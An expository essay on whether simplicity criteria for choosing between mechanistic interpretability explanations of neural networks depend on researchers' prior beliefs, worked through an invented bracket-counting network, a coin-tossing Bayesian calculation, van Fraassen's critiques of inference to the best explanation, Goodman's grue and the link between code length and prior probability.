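# Whether simplicity standards for explanations of neural networks are independent of researchers' prior beliefs

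## What it means for a simplicity standard to be independent of belief

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the causal steps inside neural networks that explain their behaviour. Researchers often find that more than one explanation fits their measurements, and they commonly choose the simpler one. A simplicity standard is any rule, formal or informal, that ranks explanations by how simple they are. Philosophers of science have long debated whether anyone can apply such a rule without relying on what they already believe. The question matters in interpretability because people hope to use these explanations to monitor and correct AI systems.

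Suppose two researchers, Ruth and Paul, study the same small network, which reads a string of eight brackets, such as (()())(), and reports whether the brackets balance. Of the 256 possible strings, 14 do. Ruth thinks the network splits the string in half. In her account, one part looks up the left half in a table of sixteen entries and gets either the number of brackets still open or a failure. Another part looks up the right half in a second table and gets the number of open brackets that half would close, and a last part checks that the two numbers agree. Paul thinks the network keeps a running count over eight steps, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. In his account, it then checks that the count never fell below zero and ended at zero.

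Ruth and Paul have shared all their data, and every experiment so far fits both of their accounts. Ruth calls hers simpler because it has three parts and Paul's has nine. Paul calls his simpler because he can state it in a sentence, while Ruth has to write out thirty-two table entries.

Ruth and Paul are invented, but published work contains disagreements much like theirs. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from one in which two teams proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model, a network trained on group multiplication. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that without systematic criteria, researchers either suspend judgement or fall back on "disparate and subjective preferences".

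### What researchers measure inside a network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Numbers that encode the input pass through layers of simple units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the results and passes on a number, called its activation for that input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can read every activation exactly and repeat every experiment perfectly, which no biologist can do with a brain. Researchers still do not know what role the activations play in the network's computation.

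Features are meant to help with that. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for a property of the input, such as a curve in an image, and for whatever inside the network encodes that property. Sometimes a single neuron encodes a property. But often one neuron responds to several unrelated properties, so many researchers look instead for directions, which are particular mixtures of activation across a layer. In the bracket network, the number of brackets still open is a property of the input, and Paul would want to find the direction that encodes it.

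A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes circuit discovery as the search for a minimal subset responsible for the behaviour. The search therefore favours smaller subsets before anyone has two finished explanations to compare.

Researchers test proposed explanations by intervening on the network. They can switch a component off (ablation), copy in its activation from a run on a different input (patching), or push activations along a chosen direction (steering). If Ruth switches off a neuron and the network starts to misjudge brackets, she learns that the neuron matters, but not what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, therefore separate a component's causal relevance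 from its causal role. They add that later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, so the effect of an ablation also depends on the rest of the network.

The measurements are less neutral than this suggests. In one study of neurons in language models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting activations to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing them with resampled values. Ruth and Paul's agreement on all the measurements is unusual, but assuming it makes it possible to examine simplicity on its own.

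### What counts as an explanation

In both of their papers, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give four conditions for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability. The explanation must concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that exist inside the network, trace an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and make predictions that could turn out false.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's intermediate activations over a stated range of inputs. Ruth's and Paul's accounts both give the right output for all 256 strings, but at most one can describe the steps in between, unless the network runs both procedures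 side by side.

Paul's account implies that some activation carries the count after the sixth bracket, so he could test it by trying to find that activation and change it. Where such an experiment is available, it is surely better than arguing about simplicity. But in larger networks, rival explanations seem to accumulate faster than researchers can eliminate them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally distinct circuits that performed the same function in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found alternative groups of neurons behind the same answers, more often when the model's confidence in its answer was low. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, compared what its rival circuits did and found that they were not interchangeable. Still, underdetermination, where the evidence fits several incompatible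 explanations equally well, seems to be normal in the field.

### Why simplicity has to break ties

Ruth and Paul's reasoning is usually called inference to the best explanation, or abduction. It means accepting, or giving more credence to, the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. In the version that the philosopher Igor Douven defends, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Art of Abduction* summarises it, how well a theory explains counts as confirmation of the theory. On this view, simplicity is one of the qualities that make a theory explain well, along with scope, fruitfulness and coherence with background knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers agree that people often reason this way, in science and in daily life, but disagree about the exact form of the inference and whether it is justified. Bas van Fraassen is the best-known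 critic of giving explanatory merit any weight of its own.

Simplicity is used to choose between explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Without a simplicity standard, interpretability researchers would also have trouble saying why some perfectly accurate explanations are poor. For any network and any input, there is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the straightforward explanation, a full record of every multiplication and addition in order. This record meets all four conditions of validity and amounts to a proof that the network gives the output it gives, but someone who reads it understands the network little better than before. Ayonrinde and Jaburi fault it on several counts, including that it treats every input separately and predicts nothing new, but the failure they single out is that it compresses nothing.

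### Three measures of simplicity

*Evaluating Explanations* sets out an Explanatory Virtues Framework, a list of qualities that researchers should use to choose between valid explanations. It draws the list from four traditions in the philosophy of science: Bayesian accounts, Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing theories, David Deutsch's demand that explanations be hard to vary, and the view that explanations should appeal to general laws. It defines most of the virtues mathematically so that different researchers will compute the same thing. It treats simplicity, being hard to vary, and fruitfulness (success on data that nobody had when the explanation was made) as the most important virtues for this choice. It offers three measures of simplicity, and a lower value is better on each.

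Parsimony is the number of entities an explanation posits. Ruth's explanation is the more parsimonious, with three entities against nine. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are wary of this measure because it is often unclear what counts as an entity, and because an intricate entity counts the same as a trivial one. For example, each of Ruth's tables counts as one entity, so if she had put all 256 strings in a single table, her explanation would have had only one entity and been as parsimonious as possible.

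Description length is the number of bits needed to state an explanation in a fixed code. Each entry in Ruth's two tables has one of four values (failure, or zero, two or four brackets open), which requires two bits, so the tables require 64 bits in total, not counting the description of the comparison. Paul can state his counting rule once and say that it repeats eight times. His explanation will probably be shorter than Ruth's if the code has short symbols for adding, subtracting and repeating, but it may not be if the code lacks them. This dependence on the code is the main difficulty with the measure.

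The Kolmogorov complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal computer. Ruth's tables are long in a plain code that encodes every entry separately. But the entries follow a pattern, and a short program that counts brackets can print all thirty-two of them. Her explanation may then be only slightly more complex than Paul's, and which of the two is simpler could depend on the choice of computer.

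Depending on the measure, Ruth's explanation clearly wins, Paul's probably wins, or the two nearly tie. Some other ties remain under every measure. For example, Paul's network could just as well be counting from right to left, with the roles of the two brackets exchanged, and that explanation has as many parts and is very nearly the same length. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that simplicity is a legitimate way to narrow the field of explanations, but that when a symmetry of the model exchanges two minimal candidates, no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them.

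It is also hard to show that an explanation is the simplest one possible. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) explains that a researcher needs only one example to show that some circuit of a given size is enough, but has to rule out every smaller circuit to show that no smaller one is enough. Most published claims of simplicity presumably compare only the few candidates that somebody thought of.

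Ayonrinde and Jaburi count simplicity among the explanatory virtues, which they define as "reliable indicators of truth" and distinguish from explanatory values, the qualities scientists happen to prize. They do not argue at length that simplicity is a virtue, and refer readers instead to the philosophers Samuel Schindler and Richard Swinburne. Later in the paper, they write that how to characterise simplicity for interpretability is "currently an open question".

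These two positions are compatible, but holding both does not help Ruth and Paul choose between their explanations. If the explanations exclude each other, parsimony and description length can't both indicate the truth about this network, so someone who says that simplicity indicates truth must also say which kind of simplicity they mean.

### Judge, measure and warrant

A simplicity standard can depend on prior belief in three ways. Prior belief here means the probability a person or method gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence at issue. It can enter through the judge who ranks the explanations, through the measure of simplicity, or through the warrant, which is the reason for trusting simplicity as a sign of truth.

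A judge's ranking of explanations is independent of belief if it would stay the same had the judge believed something else. Suppose Ruth and Paul give up on formulas and ask colleagues which account seems simpler. A programmer who writes counting loops every day may find Paul's obvious, and someone who expects networks to memorise may feel the same about Ruth's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the ideal explanation varies with the interpreter's concepts, priors and goals. Agreement among judges wouldn't show that their ranking is independent of belief, since ten programmers might agree because they had the same training.

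A formula that a computer can apply removes the judge, at least once someone has written down the explanations to be compared. It leaves the question about the measure: did setting it up require a choice that encodes a belief? Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, are unusually open about this. They split the description length of an explanation into two costs,

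$$L = L^{\text{rep}} + L^{\text{int}}$$

where the first term is the cost of describing the network's parts and their wiring, and the second is the cost of connecting those parts to human concepts. They call the first cost objective and the second subjective. But they then define the first as $L^{\text{rep}} = -\log_2 P^{\text{rep}}$, where $P^{\text{rep}}$ is a probability the researcher assigns to each way of describing the network. A description with probability one in eight costs three bits, and one with probability one in a thousand costs about ten. They recommend choosing the probabilities to favour descriptions that people can be expected to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones, and say plainly that this encodes a prior belief. So the first cost is objective in the sense that everyone who uses the same code gets the same number. The belief went in when somebody picked the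 code.

Even if everyone agrees on a measure of simplicity and Paul's explanation scores best on it, we still need a reason to think this makes it more likely that the network counts. One possible reason is that training tends to produce networks with short, regular mechanisms, but that is a claim about the world and might be false. Interpretability researchers do hold a related general belief, that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and think the whole field depends on it. Even if it is true, it gives Paul little help, because Ruth's account is understandable too.

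A standard can be independent of belief in one sense but not in another. A program that counts neurons gives the same answer whoever runs it, but using it as a simplicity standard assumes that neurons are the right things to count. Nor is the count itself a reason to think that an explanation with fewer neurons is truer.

### Dependence is not error

A standard that depends on a belief can still be good, since the belief may be true and well supported. A mercury thermometer, for example, depends on a belief about how mercury expands, and this doesn't count against it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that researchers who try to work without theoretical commitments usually end up with ones they haven't noticed, and that they should instead hold commitments for good reasons. They mention two such reasons, that a commitment suits the data and that it leads to structures people find easier to understand,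 but only the first bears on whether the commitment is true.

A standard can be independent of belief and still be useless. For example, a rule that always prefers the explanation whose author comes first alphabetically does not depend on any belief about neural networks.

The dependence becomes a problem when the explanation was supposed to test the same belief that is built into the standard. If Ruth picks a code that gives tables short descriptions because she expects networks to memorise, and then reports that the simplest explanation of her network is a table, her result mostly reflects her expectation. It helps if there is some way to discover that the belief is mistaken. Gauderis and colleagues say there is for theirs, because if the network's parts have no simpler interpretation, attempts to compress it with their recommended code will fail, and the failure is informative. That seems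 right, though in practice a failed attempt might only mean that the search was poor.

The distinction between the function a network learns and its decomposition also matters for the warrant. The function is the network's mapping from inputs to outputs, and the decomposition is the parts and steps that produce it. Ruth and Paul agree that their network sorts balanced strings from unbalanced ones, and this function is equally simple on both their accounts. They disagree about the decomposition. Gauderis and colleagues separate the two in their method by holding the function fixed while they look for the most concise way to divide up the network that computes it.

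The simplicity of a function is easy to confuse with the simplicity of the procedure that computes it, because a claim about one sounds like support for the other. A proof that training favours simple functions would help to explain why the network learned to balance brackets instead of memorising its training examples and failing on everything else. It would not decide between Ruth's and Paul's explanations, since many different procedures compute the same simple function and some of them are complicated. Favouring Paul's explanation because it is simpler would require evidence about which procedures training tends to build.

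## Inference to the best explanation and its critics, with a coin as the example

Ruth and Paul would not need evidence about training if simpler explanations were automatically more credible in every subject. Probability theory can seem to show that they are. The argument is easiest to follow with a coin, because anyone can check the numbers.

### How a flexible hypothesis pays for its flexibility

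Someone tosses a coin ten times and gets HHTHHTHHTH, which is seven heads and three tails. Under the fair-coin hypothesis (F), the probability of heads is 1/2. Under the unknown-bias hypothesis (U), it is some fixed number *p*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. F is simpler because U has a free parameter, *p*, whose value is left open.

Bayes' rule states how evidence E should change the odds between the two:

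$$\frac{P(F\mid E)}{P(U\mid E)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(U)}\times\frac{P(E\mid F)}{P(E\mid U)}$$

The first ratio on the right compares the priors. The second compares the likelihoods, the probabilities that the hypotheses give to the evidence. A fair coin produces this exact sequence with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. A coin with bias *p* produces it with probability *p*⁷(1−*p*)³, so the likelihood of the unknown-bias hypothesis is the average of that quantity over all the values *p* might have. If every value is equally probable in advance (a uniform prior), the average is

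$$\int_0^1 p^7(1-p)^3\,dp=\frac{7!\,3!}{11!}=\frac{1}{1320}$$

The likelihood ratio is 1320 to 1024, or about 1.29 to 1, in favour of the fair coin. Someone who began undecided should now be 56 per cent confident that the coin is fair, even though a bias of 0.7 fits seven heads in ten tosses better.

The fair-coin hypothesis leads without any bonus for simplicity, because the unknown-bias hypothesis also covers many values of *p* that fit badly. About 64 per cent of the values between 0 and 1 make this sequence less probable than a fair coin does. Under the unknown-bias hypothesis with a uniform prior, every number of heads from zero to ten has the same probability, 1/11, while a fair coin usually gives close to five heads. So the fair-coin hypothesis leads after any result from three to seven heads, but with eight heads it would trail by about two to one.

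A simple model fits fewer possible observations than a complex one, so it makes the ones it does fit more probable on average. Simplicity therefore has value as evidence, even without assuming that the world is simple. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, calls this the likelihood account of parsimony and finds it the most promising of the four accounts he reviews.

The size of the penalty, and even its direction, depends on the prior over *p*. Each range in the table below represents a prior that somebody might have held before the tosses, with all values in the range equally probable.

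| Values of *p* thought possible | Probability of the sequence | Odds, fair coin against this hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.00076 | 1.29 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.00017 | 5.7 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.0013 | 1 to 1.4 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.0021 | 1 to 2.1 |
| 0.7 only | 0.0022 | 1 to 2.3 |

The first four hypotheses all have one free parameter, yet the fair-coin hypothesis beats two of them and loses to the other two. Someone who knows the coin came from a workshop that makes trick coins with a bias of about 0.7 should bet that it isn't fair. (Someone who settles on 0.7 only after seeing seven heads has used the same evidence twice.) The number of parameters alone doesn't determine how large the penalty should be, or whether there should be one.

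### The best of a bad lot

The calculation compared only hypotheses in which the tosses are independent, but the sequence repeats two heads and a tail. If a machine places the coin in that pattern, the sequence has probability 1, which is 1,024 times its probability with a fair coin. Someone who had put the odds against such a machine at 10,000 to 1 should still prefer the fair coin by about ten to one, while someone who had put them at 100 to 1 should now prefer the machine by about the same margin. Someone who never thought of the machine would do the arithmetic correctly and still report that the fair coin was the best explanation.

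In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), van Fraassen objects that inference to the best explanation can only choose among hypotheses that people have proposed, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". To conclude that the winner is probably true, a person must already believe that the truth is probably among the candidates, and even a well-executed ranking can't supply that belief.

He considers the reply that people have a natural talent for thinking of the right hypotheses, perhaps through evolution. He answers that natural selection favors what worked in the past, which guarantees nothing about new theories. He also considers the reply that scientists have to choose something. A walker stranded in the mountains may jump a crevasse because a night outdoors would kill her too, but her jump doesn't show that she expects to reach the other side. Similarly, a researcher can build on the best available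 explanation without believing it.

Van Fraassen then argues that many theories, most of them never formulated, probably explain the evidence as well as our best one does. These theories are incompatible with each other, so most of them are false. If all we know about our own theory is that it belongs to this class, we should think it improbable. He thinks something is wrong with this argument, but holds that believers in inference to the best explanation cannot answer it on their own terms. The weak point seems to be the claim that we know nothing else about our theory. For example, someone who has handled many coins knows a good deal about which hypotheses about coins turn out true.

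The more modest objection is harder to answer. In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), including van Fraassen, argue that people who use the rule must give a reason to think the truth lies inside the set of explanations being considered. Van Fraassen does not have to show that it lies outside. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* concludes that the most influential attempts to defend the rule unchanged all fail, and recommends revising it. In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, Davey (2024) proposes that people may apply the rule only once they have justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations, which means using it only late in an inquiry. This revision seems reasonable, but the inference still needs beliefs it did not produce, which was van Fraassen's point.

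### A bonus that leads to a certain loss

A defender of the rule might drop the claim that the best explanation is probably true, and give only a little extra credence to hypotheses that explain well. Van Fraassen argues that this is incoherent, meaning that it commits a person to bets that together are certain to lose money.

His example is similar to the coin but uses a die. Peter is about to toss a die whose chance of landing on an ace could be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and he considers these ten hypotheses equally probable. By Bayes' rule, if the first four tosses are all aces, he should give a fifth ace a probability of 0.87. A preacher then persuades him to give extra probability to hypotheses that explain the run well, so that after four aces he will raise the probability of a fifth to 0.9.

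Before the first toss, a friend sells Peter three bets at prices that are fair by Peter's current probabilities. One pays $10,000 if the first four tosses are aces and the fifth is not, and costs $325.05. Another pays $1,300 if the first four are not all aces, and costs $970.67. The last pays $300 if the first four are all aces, and costs $76. Peter pays $1,371.72 in total.

If the first four tosses are not all aces, Peter collects $1,300, which leaves him with a net loss of $71.72. If they are all aces, he collects $300, and his friend offers to buy back the $10,000 bet. Peter now thinks the bet has one chance in ten of paying, so he sells it for $1,000. He has again received $1,300 and lost $71.72, and he could have worked out that he would lose this amount either way before he bought anything.

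The argument rests on the assumption that explanatory merit played no part in Peter's original probabilities. Suppose he had favoured the hypothesis that the die always shows aces from the start, giving it a probability of 16 per cent instead of 10 and dividing the rest equally among the other nine hypotheses. Bayes' rule alone would then have raised its probability to 0.9 after four aces. At those probabilities, the three bets would have cost about $1,300 in total, and his friend would have gained nothing. Peter's mistake was to add the bonus for explanatory merit after the evidence came in.

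The argument also assumes that Peter commits to the preacher's rule in advance. Van Fraassen accepts that a person may embrace a new hypothesis because it explains something, as long as they aren't following a rule that requires it. Someone who uses Bayes' rule to reach 56 per cent for the coin, then adds a few points because a fair coin is simpler, is in Peter's position if they do this as a policy. Someone who already had reasons to favour fair coins beforehand is not in that position.

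### Putting explanation inside Bayes' rule

Several philosophers have therefore tried to relate explanation to priors and likelihoods. Peter Lipton, whose *Inference to the Best Explanation* is the best-known book in defence of that method, thought that judgements about explanation help people estimate priors and likelihoods they could not otherwise work out. Few people, for example, calculate an integral to decide whether a coin is fair. They ask how well luck would explain the tosses, and find it a good explanation of seven heads in ten but a poor one of ten in ten. Their doubt about luck in the second case agrees with the calculation, since ten heads would favour the unknown-bias hypothesis by about 93 to 1.

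This answers the charge of incoherence, because the judgement is a way of applying Bayes' rule and adds nothing to the result. But people's sense of a good explanation may lead them to roughly the right probabilities in one field and mislead them in another. Psychologists have run experiments on how much people overvalue simple explanations.

Henderson (2014), in *Bayesianism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, thinks that Bayesians don't need explanation as a guide. If they choose their priors for their own reasons, the preference for better explanations will emerge in the likelihoods. Her example is that planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. In Copernicus's theory, this happens because the earth overtakes them or they overtake it, whereas in Ptolemy's, somebody has to set the sizes and speeds of extra circles to produce it. Until those are set, Ptolemy's theory allows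 many other patterns of motion, so it gives the observed one a lower probability.

The fair coin's lead of 1.29 to 1 emerged in this way. A person can adopt the uniform prior because they know nothing about the bias, without considering simplicity. Another standard prior for people who know nothing, due to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight near 0 and 1. It gives the sequence a probability of 1/1833, which increases the fair coin's lead to 1.79 to 1. The fair coin is ahead under both priors, which is encouraging for Henderson, but the size of its lead depends on which prior is used, and neither would suit the customer of the trick-coin workshop.

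Weisberg (2009), however, argues in *Locating IBE in the Bayesian Framework* that van Fraassen's argument is a bigger problem for such reconciliations than most writers suppose, at least if priors are a matter of personal opinion. One way out is to hold that some priors are objectively correct and that explanatory merit helps to determine which.

In *Simplicity as Evidence of Truth* (1997), Richard Swinburne holds that, other things being equal, the simplest hypothesis is the most likely to be true, and that we know this a priori. Part of his reason is that we could not learn it from experience. The past success of simple theories in science fits countless patterns, including one in which they stop succeeding tomorrow, and the usual reason for dismissing such patterns is that they are less simple than the one in which simple theories keep succeeding.

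The circle is real, but it does not establish Swinburne's conclusion, because it might equally mean that no general justification exists. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made a related argument, in which he gave a substantial prior probability to the universe's being simple. Van Fraassen thinks this argument confuses a simple structure in the world with the world's being easy for us to describe. A frog that notices only moving objects catches plenty of flies, but its success is not evidence about the still objects around it.

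Van Fraassen adds that a simple whole can have complicated parts. For example, the living descendants of Geoffrey of Monmouth are easy to specify by ancestry but very hard to specify by where they live or their blood types. Similarly, a short training program can produce a network, but a particular part of that network may not have a short description.

### Facts about the subject

Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, doubts that simplicity has a single justification, a priori or otherwise. He suggests that appeals to simplicity usually work only because of empirical assumptions about the subject, and that those assumptions differ from problem to problem.

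In Sober's example, Al and Beth are in a room overlooking a lake, and both come to believe that there is a sailboat with a red sail outside. Either they looked at the same object, which is the simpler explanation, or they looked at different ones. Sober shows that a common object makes their agreement more probable, given a safe assumption about eyesight: each of them is more likely to form the belief when looking at a red-sailed boat than when looking at something else.

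The comparison depends on prior probabilities as well as likelihoods, and here the priors depend on how many objects are on the lake. If there are *r* objects and each person picks one at random, the chance that they pick the same one is 1/*r*. The common object is then the more probable explanation only if its likelihood is more than *r* − 1 times the other's. Suppose that one object in twenty is a red-sailed boat, and that people form the belief 90 per cent of the time when they look at one and 1 per cent of the time otherwise. The common object then makes the agreement about 14 times as probable. That is enough to favour the simpler explanation if there are ten objects on the lake, where the factor must exceed nine, but not if there are twenty, where it must exceed 19.

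The case for a fair coin depends on a similar fact, that mints make coins nearly symmetrical. This gives people a good reason to assign the fair coin a substantial prior, which nobody would do for a drawing pin. If every bias from 0 to 1 were equally probable, the probability of a bias of exactly one half would be zero, and no sequence of tosses could raise it. Sober raises this difficulty for Jeffreys, who wanted to give simpler equations higher priors. A straight line is a parabola whose squared term is exactly zero, and Sober compares expecting that value to expecting a dart to land exactly at the start of a mile-long line.

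John Norton holds a related view, the material theory of induction. On this theory, no inductive rule is valid everywhere, and facts about each subject justify the inferences made in it. An appeal to simplicity is then shorthand for background facts. For example, tide forecasters fit their records with waves whose periods match the motions of the moon and sun. They choose these curves on the basis of astronomy, though a different family might look simpler. Norton treats appeals to the best explanation the same way.

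Some evidence for this view comes from fields where simplicity counts against a theory. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, cites Salmon's remark that anthropologists and sociologists may find a very simple hypothesis implausible because it is probably an oversimplification. They have learned that most social events have several causes. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, rejects even the weak general claim that, other things being equal, the more parsimonious of two theories is more probable.

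Sober does describe one justification for parsimony that applies to much of science. Models with many adjustable parameters tend to fit the noise in the data and then predict new data badly. McIntyre accepts this justification but argues that it doesn't apply to philosophy, where the data are not noisy in the relevant sense. It doesn't apply to Ruth and Paul either, because they can read every activation exactly and check all 256 strings, so they have no noise to fit.

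In a review of Sober's later book on the subject, Velasco says Sober thinks that parsimony, when it has any value, always reduces to something else. On this view, people could stop mentioning parsimony without losing any good inferences, but Velasco is not sure that they could.

### Can mathematics replace the facts?

Showing that simpler hypotheses are more probable, without assuming anything about their subject, would undermine Sober's view. Huemer reviews two arguments that come close. One starts from the premise that there is a simplest possible theory but no most complex one. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so they must shrink towards zero as complexity increases without limit. This is correct, but it constrains only the probabilities of very complex theories, so a hypothesis with nine parts can still be more probable than one with three.

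The other argument is that complex theories are more numerous, so each gets a smaller share of the probability. White (2005), in *Why favour simplicity?*, develops a version of this argument, hoping to show that a preference for simplicity needs only a modest assumption. As Smith (2008) reconstructs it in *Oversimplification*, White imagines a sealed box with a dial that moves a pointer. After a few trials, many functions from dial position to pointer position still fit the results. More complex mechanisms can compute more functions. White concludes that simpler functions are more probable, provided that the mechanism is not considerably more likely to be complex than simple.

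Suppose that simple mechanisms can compute 10 functions, and complex mechanisms can compute those and 990 others. Someone who thinks both kinds of mechanism equally likely, and considers all the functions that each kind can compute equally probable, gives each of the 10 a probability of 0.0505 and each of the other 990 a probability of 0.0005. Even someone who is 95 per cent sure that the mechanism is complex gives each of the 10 about six times the probability of each of the other 990. Smith points out that on this reading White's modest assumption is unnecessary, because the 10 simple functions are each more probable than the others whatever one believes about the mechanism.

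The preference comes from treating functions as equally probable within each kind of mechanism. If all 1,000 functions are equally probable from the start, each gets a probability of 0.001 and the preference disappears. White replies that the choice of grouping is not arbitrary. When we guess how many children a new neighbour has, we spread our belief over the possible numbers of children, not over the ways they could be distributed among the rooms. Smith answers that with a pair of dice, it is sensible to spread belief over the 36 arrangements, not the 11 totals.

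Smith's argument seems the stronger one in this exchange, for a reason that supports Sober. We can judge which possibilities to treat as equally likely for dice and families because we know how dice fall and something about how families grow. If we know nothing about a box, we have no reason to prefer either grouping. Smith also questions White's measure of a mechanism's complexity, since two irregular gears can produce a very complicated function.

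Huemer's preferred account also depends on facts. If a lamp and a computer go off at the same moment, a power failure is a better explanation than two separate faults, because separate faults would rarely coincide. But if someone comes home after six months and finds both off, two faults are more probable, because power failures are short and one would have to be under way at that moment. A power failure is the simpler explanation in both cases, but Huemer says its simplicity is irrelevant in the second, as Sober would expect.

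### Consequences for judge and warrant

For van Fraassen, a judge's preference for an explanation is no reason to believe it. In a passage from his earlier work that Lange quotes elsewhere, he calls judgements of simplicity "specifically human concerns". If he is right, Ruth and Paul may each work with the explanation they find simpler, but their preference is no evidence about the network. Lipton lets the judge's sense of a good explanation guide belief, and how well warranted the belief is then depends on how well that sense tracks the probabilities. A programmer's feeling that Paul's counter is the natural solution would be evidence only if networks tend to solve problems as programmers do.

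Henderson's account doesn't need a judge once someone has fixed the hypotheses and the priors, but its justification is then only as good as those priors. Swinburne's justification needs no evidence about networks, but it is still a prior, and a judge or a formula still has to settle which of the two explanations is simpler. White's argument, even if it succeeded, would favour simple functions, which doesn't help Ruth and Paul because they already know the function. On Sober's and Norton's views, they would need to find out how training works.

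The likelihood account favours Paul without any such inquiry only if we ignore how the network was trained. The 64 bits in Ruth's tables have 2⁶⁴ possible settings, and only a handful pick out the balanced strings. If all the settings were equally probable in advance, the probability of the network's behaviour under her hypothesis would be less than one in a billion billion. It would be much higher under Paul's, because his rule has far fewer settings. But somebody trained this network to recognise balanced strings, and successful training would have filled in Ruth's tables correctly. Given that, both hypotheses make the behaviour nearly certain, and Paul's advantage disappears.

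## Description length and the choice of language

Since the likelihoods are equal, Ruth and Paul might try to settle the matter by measuring whose explanation is shorter. But the length of an explanation depends on the language they use. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the shorter of two claims in one language can be the longer in another.

### Grue and green

In a 1955 book, Goodman gives an example that uses an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" thus fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds that miners first dig up in 2051.

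Whether green is simpler than grue depends on which words a language treats as basic. Most people would say that green is simpler, because the definition of grue mentions a date. Goodman answered by adding a second word, bleen. An object is bleen if someone observes it before 2050 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who had grown up with grue and bleen would need a date to define green. They would say that an object is green if someone observes it before 2050 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. This definition has the same form as our definition of grue.

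The same thing can happen inside a network, without any dates. Suppose Ruth describes two neurons by their activations *x* and *y*, while Paul uses the mixtures *u* = *x* + *y* and *v* = *x* − *y*. Ruth can write *x* > 1 where Paul needs *u* + *v* > 2, and Paul can write *u* > 1 where Ruth needs *x* + *y* > 1. Ruth could object that her variables are the natural ones because networks apply part of their arithmetic to each neuron separately. That may be a good reason to prefer them, but it relies on a fact about networks rather than on brevity. Researchers studying a network that plays the board game Othello faced a choice of this kind when they had to label pieces either by colour or by owner.

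Goodman's own solution was to prefer the word with the better record of use, a quality he called entrenchment. People have made many predictions using "green" and none using "grue". He appealed to past practice because little else distinguishes the two words. The evidence so far fits both, logic alone favors neither, and the length of their definitions depends on which words a person starts with.

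Entrenchment explains why people expect green emeralds, but a community that had always spoken of grue could apply the same rule and expect blue ones. Entrenchment is also less helpful in a young field. Counters and lookup tables are well entrenched among programmers, but their track record comes from software that people wrote themselves.

### How a code amounts to a prior

Description length is measured in bits instead of words, so choosing a language means choosing a code. A code assigns each explanation a string of 0s and 1s, called its codeword. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where one ends. A prefix code for three explanations could use the codewords 0, 10 and 11.

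Now imagine tossing a fair coin, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails, until one of the codewords appears. The codeword 0 appears with probability 1/2, and 10 and 11 with probability 1/4 each. In general, a codeword of length *L* appears with probability 2 to the power −*L*. Because no codeword begins another, at most one of them can appear, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1:

$$\sum_E 2^{-L(E)}\le 1$$

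This is the Kraft inequality. It means that the lengths of any prefix code define a set of probabilities:

$$P(E)=2^{-L(E)},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad L(E)=-\log_2 P(E)$$

If the probabilities derived from code lengths sum to less than 1, the remainder can go to an imaginary outcome that never occurs. Probabilities can also be converted into code lengths by giving each explanation a codeword of −log₂ *P*(*E*) bits, rounded up, so that an explanation with probability 0.3 gets two bits. Rounding up can only reduce the sum in the Kraft inequality, and a prefix code exists for any lengths that satisfy that inequality. Code lengths and probabilities are therefore interchangeable apart from rounding, and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses this to interpret a complexity measure as a prior.

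In bits, the product of prior and likelihood in Bayes' rule becomes a sum, where *D* is the data:

$$-\log_2\big[P(E)\,P(D\mid E)\big]=L(E)+L(D\mid E)$$

The first term on the right is the length of the explanation, and the second is the length of the data for someone who already has the explanation. The explanation with the shortest total is the most probable. For example, the sequence of seven heads and three tails takes 10 bits under the fair-coin hypothesis and 10.37 bits under the unknown-bias hypothesis with a uniform prior. The difference of 0.37 bits is the base-2 logarithm of the fair coin's 1.29-to-1 advantage.

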